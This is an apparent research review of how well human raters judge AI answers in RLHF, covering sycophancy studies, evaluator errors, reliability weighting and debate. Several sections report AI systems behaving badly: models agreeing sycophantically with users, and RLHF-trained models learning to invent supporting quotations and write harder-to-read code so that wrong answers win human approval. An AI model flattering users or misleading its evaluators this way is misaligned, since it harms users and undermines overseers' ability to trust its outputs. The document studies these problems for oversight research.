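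These results could have other explanations. Everyone in the second experiment talked to an AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves rather than the sycophantic version making them overconfident. Nobody independently judged who was to blame in those real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The first experiment avoids this problem by using disputes the forum had voted on, but its participants only imagined themselves in the situation.

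### Sycophancy in current models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 AI models on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. The share of answers that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with the Claude models near the bottom. This spread suggests that high rates are avoidable and that developers' choices about data and training matter a great deal. However, a low rate alone doesn't prove that a model has good judgement about when to agree, because the messages contained only claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and a model that challenged everything would also have scored close to zero.

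On average, models gave in 34.2% of the time to users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message also raised the average sycophancy rate by 7 percentage points. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to information about the user and not just to the presence of a profile. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. The profiles in this test described invented people, so the size of the effect for real users is uncertain.

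Sycophancy can also come from AI raters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings of an AI judge. Claude had written the judge's criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy. But some of the criteria rewarded agreement, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of the 20 values, a model trained to show the value was more sycophantic than one trained to show its opposite, by about 3 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this result, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Replacing people with an AI judge can therefore reintroduce the bias through the criteria, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

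### The judgement a person would give on reflection

These records contain what people chose, how they scored an answer, or which button they pressed. To measure a rationality gap, we would also need to know what they would have said after thinking it over with all the relevant evidence. When a PRISM participant scores the same answer 87 and then 54, we can't tell from the dataset which score, if either, she would stand by.

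The same is true of agreement. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about a quarrel with her sister may be making a mistake she would later regret, or she may have wanted comfort that evening and rightly valued it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't determine which from the thumbs-up alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by having a grader decide when agreement is appropriate, but that replaces the user's considered view with the grader's standard.

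Better tools for analysing ratings help with only part of this problem. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which features raters in a dataset favour, without guessing them in advance. It could reveal an unexpected preference, but people would still have to decide whether that preference is a mistake. Outside researchers also see little of the data that matters most. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

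A developer could get closer to considered judgements by asking people to rate again a week later, or after they have heard the other side of the quarrel. Even then, a changed rating might reflect a new mood rather than better reasoning. The problem is much easier for questions with known answers, because researchers can count an evaluator's mistakes without asking what she really wanted.

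## Experiments in which people grade AI answers whose correctness is known

To count an evaluator's mistakes, researchers need a more reliable verdict on each answer than the evaluator's own. This verdict, called a gold label, may come from an answer key, a long list of software tests, or people who checked the answer without a time limit. Gold labels can also be wrong, and then an evaluator's correct judgement is counted as a mistake. The evaluators in these experiments worked without help from AI.

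### Confident wording

Crowd workers miss most factual errors in AI answers, and they miss more when the answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five AI models for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They used hidden instructions to make the models write normally, confidently, hesitantly, simply or technically. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

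| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | Largest share the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowd's figure by the researchers'. This ratio is an upper limit, because some of what crowd workers marked as errors may have been correct. A developer who had only the crowd's figures would conclude that the confident answers were the most accurate and the hesitant ones the least, but the researchers' checks suggest the opposite.

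The comparison between styles is less certain than the table suggests. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly, there were about 60 in each style, and the difference between 20% and 25% is only two or three answers. Hesitant answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, so the styles differed in more than tone. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But these problems are too small to explain why the crowd found errors in 4% of the normal answers while the researchers found them in 20%.

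An earlier experiment in the same paper examined how much each kind of error lowers an answer's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. People may care more about facts than this result suggests, because the analysis relied on errors that crowd workers had marked. If the workers missed as many errors as in the later experiment, the true effect of a factual error on ratings would be hard to detect.

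Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and relevance doesn't guarantee separate judgements either. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression probably affected the other ratings.

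Two later experiments had conflicting results on tone. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, and found that a confident or tentative tone made little difference to their judgements. However, the test of tone was weak, because participants tended to think the chatbot sounded confident however the advice was phrased. The study also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy.

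In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. They had planted errors in most of the explanations and assigned the tone at random. Confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. Confident wording seems to have made readers less watchful, but it hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

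Other surface features can have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were of doubtful credibility or relevance.

### Training a model to win approval

Hosking and colleagues told models to sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even without such an instruction.

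The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 3,700 words (5,000 tokens) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average.

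Wen and colleagues first trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate human answers. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments.
- For reading, a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a reward for passing the two easiest tests.

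The programming reward imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's ratings (0.63).

The study hired 45 readers and 20 programmers as evaluators and kept the 35 readers and 10 programmers who passed a trial phase. The remaining readers were experienced, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The remaining programmers were students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

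| Training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues emphasise the increases in the false positive rate, which were 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (first and last rows). They calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise comes from how the model answered, not from a shift towards harder questions.

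Each reading question had only two possible answers, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the training, so the results don't depend on a few gullible people.

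### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model's mistakes were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence or switched from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. Afterwards it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer and the argument stayed consistent. For example, when asked about the effect of moving funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

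The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the fault in the original model's program because it was in a separate function, but they approved the trained model's program.

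This is partly because a program only had to pass two easy tests to earn the reward, and evaluators also happened to check programs with easy tests.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

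### Was the training realistic?

The most serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The models could score an argument on how plausible it sounded, but could not check whether it was true.

The model being trained saw at most the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as not containing enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the training with the general reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward mainly by arguing better.

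Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the passage.

They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether evaluators would have accepted more of the 28% of answers that were still wrong. They retrained the model with only one of the three rewards. In the programming task, the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

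A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose because real evaluators can't check a long source for every answer. The second point is only partly convincing. The human evaluators in the experiment had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model didn't see it at all. A developer who wanted accurate answers would also try to give the model the text it must answer questions about.

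The measurements of human error still stand, since the evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, at least for reading. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward depends on persuasiveness but not correctness. That fault was avoidable in this set-up, but it could arise naturally when people rate answers that nobody can check.

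### Newer models and more capable evaluators

Models with 7 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards, and three minutes is a short time. Later experiments partly address these limitations, but none repeats the before-and-after comparison with people judging a leading model.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 undergraduates judge AI answers to competition-style maths problems. The students had passed a test of their ability to find errors in AI solutions, and had up to four minutes per problem without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's explanation. Each condition had about 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

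These students were much more accurate than the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that students who are good at maths can solve a problem themselves and compare results, while readers without time to read the passage have to rely on the argument they are shown.

Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to study training on a larger scale. For one small model, Tulu 3.1, they looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, raters who saw its explanations caught 72% of these errors. After further training on preferences, the figure fell to 60%. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding, but AI models supplied both the ratings and the preferences for Tulu 3, so the result provides little direct evidence about human judgement.

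Explanations from more accurate models also tended to be less useful for catching errors. One possible reason is that better models are more persuasive when they are wrong. Another is that a strong model gets few of these questions wrong, and those few are probably the hardest to check. Comparing models can't separate these two reasons.

Human labels for the work of AI agents also contain errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful and judged 8 of them (about 27%) to be failures. This is not a false positive rate, because the sample contained no runs that the annotators had rejected. With only 30 runs, the true share of wrong approvals could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%. Some of the disagreement may also come from the paper's own rules about what counts as success.

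### Rationality scores and the quality of feedback

If reasoning errors cause bad ratings, people who do well on reasoning tests should give better ones. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave ten participants with university degrees a 20-question rationality test and grouped them by score. Each participant then judged whether GPT-4 had correctly answered each of 25 multiple-choice questions about rationality.

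The researchers measured retest consistency, the share of judgements that stayed the same when a participant judged the same answers again. They also measured "bias deviation", the average difference between a participant's judgements and the expert labels. Because each judgement is coded as 0 or 1, this is the share of judgements that disagree with the labels, so it includes random slips as well as errors that lean the same way.

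| Group | Retest consistency | Deviation from expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rationality scores | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Lower rationality scores | 0.45 | 0.34 |

These differences are very large, but the experiment is weak evidence. It had only ten participants, and the paper doesn't say how many were in each group. A single psychology PhD student wrote all the expert labels, so wherever she made a mistake, participants who were right were marked wrong. The description of the groups is also confusing, because the results section attributes the better ratings to "legal experts" and the worse ones to the general population, but the methods section mentions no legal experts.

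The figures for the lower group are also hard to reconcile. If someone is wrong 34% of the time and her errors in the two rounds are unrelated, she would be right both times on 44% of the answers and wrong both times on 12%, so about 55% of her judgements would stay the same. Real people should be more consistent, because they remember some answers and find the same questions hard, but the reported figure is 45%. This could be chance in such a small sample, or the two measures may come from different questions.

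A larger version of this experiment would still be hard to interpret, because participants who did well on rationality questions were then better at marking answers to such questions, which is partly the same skill. Stanovich and West found only modest correlations between different reasoning tasks, so the advantage would probably be smaller for evaluators who check summaries or code. Alsagheer and colleagues may well be right that evaluators' reasoning matters, but their figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much.

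### Reasoning, knowledge and time

None of these experiments gave some evaluators more time than others, so the effect of time can only be inferred. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task take about 15 minutes to read at a typical 250 words a minute, but evaluators had three minutes. Lack of time probably explains many of the wrong answers they accepted before reinforcement learning. It can't by itself explain why they accepted more afterwards, because the time limit stayed the same.

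The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and the typical worker made more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. They were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few people could check two answers properly in that time.

An ideal reasoner with only three minutes would still miss some invented quotations. But she would treat an unchecked quotation as weak evidence, especially one used to support the model's own answer, and she should seldom do worse than a coin toss. The 58.5% error rate is therefore the best sign of a reasoning gap in Wen and colleagues' results, though it appeared with only one of the two rewards used for the reading task.

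People's own knowledge matters most when an answer doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, only 11% of people accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, perhaps because fewer of them knew about those symptoms. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between trust and how well people thought they understood health information, but this confidence is a poor measure of medical knowledge. The researchers also labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician.

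Park and colleagues come closest to testing reasoning alone, because readers could spot some of the planted errors without outside knowledge. When an explanation contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, so about three in ten missed the contradiction. The share reporting an error was 66% when the explanation included details that were in neither the picture nor the text, and only 39% when an important step was missing. When the explanation had no errors, 16% still reported one. Some readers may have skimmed, since each judged a single explanation and had little reason to study it, but the results barely changed when the researchers excluded fast responses.

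A better experiment would show all evaluators the same wrong answers, giving one group unlimited time, another the facts they need, and a third both. Any errors the third group still made could be attributed to faulty reasoning.

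## Trials of better elicitation, selection and weighting of evaluators

If some people judge AI outputs better than others, a developer can improve the feedback by choosing evaluators more carefully. It can also change how it asks for ratings or how much each one counts in training.

### Superjudges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed looking for "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, to judge debates. In debate, a training method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The systems learn that honest arguments win if the judge can follow and check arguments she could not have come up with herself, but they learn to exploit the biases of a weak judge. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates these two outcomes. If so, a modest difference between judges could have a large effect on the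 trained system. They called this only an intuition, and noted that the threshold might vary a lot from question to question.

Irving and Askell suggested finding superjudges by testing people on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judges don't. This helps only if judging ability carries over to other subjects. Expertise often doesn't, but they thought the ability to evaluate arguments might.

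Irving and Askell also hoped to filter judges without an answer key, for example by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Researchers would still have to validate these filters on questions with known answers, and the two warned that a filter can bias the choice of judges. For instance, a filter that keeps people who agree with the majority would remove the 15% who get the Linda problem right.

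### Screening by rationality score

Alsagheer and colleagues propose that developers screen evaluators with a reasoning test and give more weight to reliable ones. They argue that weak evaluators can dilute the judgements of strong ones in a majority vote. Suppose one evaluator is right 92% of the time and two others are right 66% of the time, as the error rates of their two groups imply. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the majority is right only 85% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the strong evaluator alone. The best weights are the logarithms of each person's odds of being right, which are 2.4 for the strong evaluator and 0.7 for each weak one. With these weights, it would take four weak evaluators who agreed with each other to outvote the strong one. This example shows why screening could matter, but the error rates come from an experiment with ten people,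 so it doesn't show how well screening works.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits barely predict inconsistency, which seems to count against screening evaluators. They also found no separate cluster of bad evaluators whom a developer could remove.

Both results could be right, because none of the traits is labelled as a test of reasoning and the tasks differed. Alsagheer and colleagues used questions with right answers, but someone who reasons well about probability may still have no settled view on how harmful a request is. Evaluators can also be consistent without being accurate. The safest conclusion is that developers should test people on a sample of the work they will do, rather than infer their ability from their background or from puzzles.

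Such a test has to be fairly long. Suppose a developer sets a pass mark of 75% to separate evaluators who are right 80% of the time from those who are right 65% of the time. With 20 items, about a quarter of the weaker evaluators would pass and a fifth of the stronger ones would fail. With 100 items, these figures fall to about 2% and 9%.

### Whose judgement the test should measure

OpenAI used a 75% threshold when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its own researchers less often than that. Whether this is a good test depends on what the evaluators are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles:

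- **Extension:** evaluators apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers can select people who agree with them and overrule anyone who doesn't.
- **Evidence:** evaluators help the designers find something out. If this is a fact, the designers should select for knowledge. If it is what the public thinks, they need a representative sample.
- **Authority:** evaluators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Removing those who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose.

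OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT as aligned to their own preferences, so screening evaluators for agreement with the researchers fitted their main aim. But this agreement measures accuracy only where the researchers are right. If they also overrate a confident tone, the screen will favour evaluators who share that bias.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that evaluators judge and deciding what role evaluators should play for each. A developer could then require medical training for evaluators who judge advice on drug doses, but recruit a cross-section of the public to judge whether a joke is offensive.

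### Teaching people the rule that the algorithm assumes

Even a capable evaluator can answer a different question from the one the learning algorithm's designers assumed. Suppose an AI agent skips its tests and happens to deliver a working program. One evaluator may approve because the program works, while another may object because skipping the tests was a bad decision. If the algorithm is designed to treat feedback as a judgement of results alone, it will misinterpret the second evaluator's objection.

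In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing what the algorithm assumes about their answers. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Everyone learned these values first, so the researchers knew what a good route was worth.

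The researchers steered people towards one of two rules for comparing routes, partial return or regret. Under partial return, the better route is the one that has earned more points so far. Under regret, it is the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. In an example adapted from theirs, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one under partial return, while buying either counts as a poor decision under regret.

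The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule in an untreated control group and in the group that the researchers steered towards that rule.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's value under the rule | 39 to 43 | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a different game | 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
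| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

The first method is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true values, and a developer who already knew them would not need the ratings. Teaching is more practical. Participants learned to calculate the quantity, then practised on pairs of routes with feedback. The last method only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

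People moved further towards partial return than towards regret, probably because they were already fairly close to regret. Teaching people regret had no effect once the game changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people taught regret found it harder to focus and rated their understanding of the rule lower than those taught partial return. In a version of the game with random events, a question worded to steer people towards a third rule significantly increased their agreement with regret instead.

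Most of these groups were very small. Each person made about 50 choices, and the significance tests count choices rather than people, so they probably overstate how confident we should be that the results would hold for other people.

The percentages measure whether people followed a rule, not whether they judged well. People who had learned partial return followed it even though they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. The researchers also trained reward functions on the choices. Most of the interventions improved the reward functions, but teaching partial return made them worse when the game stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of learning from that rule.

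The two rules differ only when people judge a series of actions, so this method is of little use for rating single chatbot answers. It could be more useful for AI agents that do long tasks, where evaluators need to know whether they are judging the result or the decisions that led to it.

### Repeated items and a "can't tell" option

Checking evaluators by repeating some items costs less than teaching them a rule, but Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If 5% of the items are repeats, each person must rate 300 to 400 items, so the check works for regular evaluators but not for someone who rates only 50 answers.

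Repeating items mainly identifies evaluators who answer at random, and it can make a biased evaluator look good. The noisy evaluator in the earlier example, who picks the accurate answer 55% of the time, would repeat her own choice only about 51% of the time. The evaluator who overrates a confident tone would repeat hers about 69% of the time, so a developer who kept the more consistent of the two would keep the biased one.

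To test whether wording affects ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing 10% to 15% of items in two equivalent versions, showing each version to different people and comparing the average ratings. They estimate that 1,000 rewordings would take perhaps two to four hours of skilled work, which must be too low, since it allows at most 15 seconds for each.

Evaluation forms can also let evaluators say that they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers, so this option may keep some non-attitudes out of the data.

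The delivery game had a "can't tell" button, which people seldom used. In the teaching experiment, the untrained group chose it 27 times out of 500, compared with 9 for those who had learned regret and 3 for those who had learned partial return. A clear rule apparently left people with fewer doubts. The researchers dropped these answers, which is reasonable when someone doesn't understand the comparison. But if someone understands it and finds the two options equally good, the answer implies that their rewards are close. A rating form should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate options, though neither study tested whether this improves a reward model.

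### Weighting evaluators by their reliability

Developers can also keep every rating and give less weight to the doubtful ones. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate the rewards and each worker's reliability from the same comparisons. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and training the model with those probabilities as weights. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each comparison its own probability that some outside factor flipped the evaluator's real preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also accounts for how far evaluators agree on each pair.

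A method that relied only on agreement between evaluators could make a shared bias worse, because it would treat the biased majority as reliable. Correcting such a bias requires information from outside the ratings.

### Lowering beta for a suspect choice

Horter and colleagues get this information from an AI judge. The judge looks at the question, the two answers and the evaluator's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns D into a rationality parameter for that one comparison:

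β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which beta falls to one half, and k sets how sharply beta falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so beta is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. The reward model learns from the usual choice formula with this beta in place of a fixed one, so a choice with a beta close to zero has little influence.

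Suppose four people compare the same two answers. Three choose the biased answer, each with a D of 0.5, and one chooses the sound answer, with a D of 0.3. With beta fixed at 1, the reward that best fits these choices is 1.1 higher for the biased answer. With the adjusted betas, the one choice of the sound answer outweighs the other three, and the reward is about 2.6 higher for that answer.

The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 30,000 test cases written to reveal cognitive biases in AI models. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to a sound answer and a biased one. They then simulated the human labels, with three quarters of them favouring the biased answer. They fitted a reward model to the labels, used it to train a small language model (Mistral 7B), and measured how often the trained model picked the sound answer on new cases. They also varied the proportion of biased labels.

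| Biased labels for each sound label | Accuracy with beta fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of beta, and random values, did no better than 1. The 1.8% is so low because reinforcement learning turned a three-to-one majority for the biased answer into a nearly unanimous one. The untrained model picked the sound answer 42.4% of the time, and the adjusted method raised that by 25 percentage points. This gain is a fairer measure of the method's benefit than the 66-point gap between the two trained models.

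On a second dataset, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed values, though on only 21 test questions. Training on CogBias hardly changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the method doesn't seem to have damaged its other abilities.

### How far the result carries over to real ratings

The labels came from a simulation, with no human evaluators. Every wrong label followed a known bias, and one answer in each pair was clearly better. Real ratings mix several biases with gaps in knowledge, differences in taste and carelessness, and the judge would have to tell these apart.

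Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by calibrating it on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its scores for the biases on which they tended to point the wrong way. They also used cases with known answers to choose θ and k. A developer with a million ordinary chatbot ratings wouldn't know which bias, if any, each comparison involves, so it couldn't apply the same correction.

The method also depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with fixed weighting, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time. For the four types identified less than 55% of the time, it raised accuracy by at most one point, but did not lower it.

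The experiment lacks an important comparison with a model trained only on the judge's verdicts, without the simulated people. Such a model might have done better, since the calibrated judge identified the biased answer in a pair 82.2% of the time, while the model trained with its help was right 67.6% of the time. Real evaluators often know things that an AI judge doesn't, so combining the two could work better than using either alone, but this experiment can't show that.

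### Discounting the question or the answer

In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan had earlier adjusted the choice formula to account for how well an evaluator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. When they tested this in a setting where evaluators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

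According to Horter and colleagues, that approach estimates reliability from the situation, such as the question's difficulty or the time the evaluator took, rather than from the answer she chose. They object that this also discounts the especially valuable choices of people who get a hard question right. In a test on their smaller dataset, a beta based only on the situation gave an accuracy of 9.4%, no better than a fixed beta, while one based only on the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

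This did not test Singhal and colleagues' own method, and the simulated data put any such method at a disadvantage. If three out of four labels on every question are wrong, giving all four the same lower beta leaves the wrong answer in the majority. Discounting hard questions can work when most labels on the easy ones are correct, because the reward model can then learn to reward accuracy on the easy questions and apply this to the hard ones. The better method therefore depends on whether a bias affects nearly all comparisons or mainly the difficult ones.

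Both methods treat a doubtful choice as weak evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling the evaluator's beliefs, which could preserve more of the information in her choice. If she approved an installation only because she wrongly believed it had worked, her approval is still good evidence that she wants working installations.

### The charge of paternalism

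All of this lets a developer or an AI judge decide that what someone chose is not what she really prefers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but answer that they reinterpret choices only in situations where many psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They add that although mental shortcuts may serve people well when time is short, a developer shouldn't pass them on to an AI model whose users may accept its answers with little questioning.

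This is a good answer for the Linda problem, where the popular choice breaks a rule of probability that most people would accept on reflection. It is weaker for choices that depend on taste. Horter and colleagues' examples of bias include caring more about losses than about equal gains, and strongly preferring earlier rewards. Someone who picks the cautious investment plan may be making a mistake, or may just hate losing money. Psychologists have shown that many people choose this way, but that doesn't settle whether the choice is a mistake.

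The objection also depends on which of Coyne's roles the evaluators have. If they stand in for the designers or help to establish a fact, discounting a probable mistake does them no wrong. If the developer wants to know what the public prefers, discounting preferences it considers irrational distorts the result. If the developer has also told the public that representative people decided how the system behaves, it is claiming that the result has an authority the process didn't give it. Coyne warns that such claims can make developers seem less responsible for harmful outputs than they are.

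A developer could avoid much of the problem by asking the evaluator again. Irving and Askell define the right answer as roughly the one people would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the knowledge and time they needed. When the judge suspects a bias, the rating form could explain the concern and let the evaluator keep or change her choice. This would take more work than adjusting beta, and a persuasive explanation could itself mislead her. But if she understands the concern and still prefers the cautious plan, the developer has a much better reason to give her choice full weight.

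## Trials of helping evaluators with AI

An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. A reader with ten minutes may not notice that clause 4 of a long contract contradicts clause 31, but she can confirm it quickly once an AI assistant gives her the two clause numbers. Scalable oversight, which aims to let people reliably judge AI systems more capable than themselves, relies heavily on good arguments being easier to check than to find. Researchers have tested this approach by having AI argue with itself, collect evidence or divide up the work, then measuring whether people's verdicts improved.

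### Debate and the threshold conjecture

The best-known proposal is debate, for which Irving and Askell wanted superjudges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of two AI systems recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the fast service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to check that claim, rather than everything that might matter about the two destinations. If both systems are good at foreseeing which arguments would lose, the exchange is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

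Irving and Askell tried debate with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. One debater lied about the animal, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could expose the lie. The games were informal, though, and a judge could spoil them by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is harder for a liar.

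Irving and Askell's threshold conjecture is that debate would backfire with weak judges. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A judge with a strong confirmation bias may accept a misleading source and ignore the explanation of what is wrong with it, and a system trained to win debates would learn to supply such sources.

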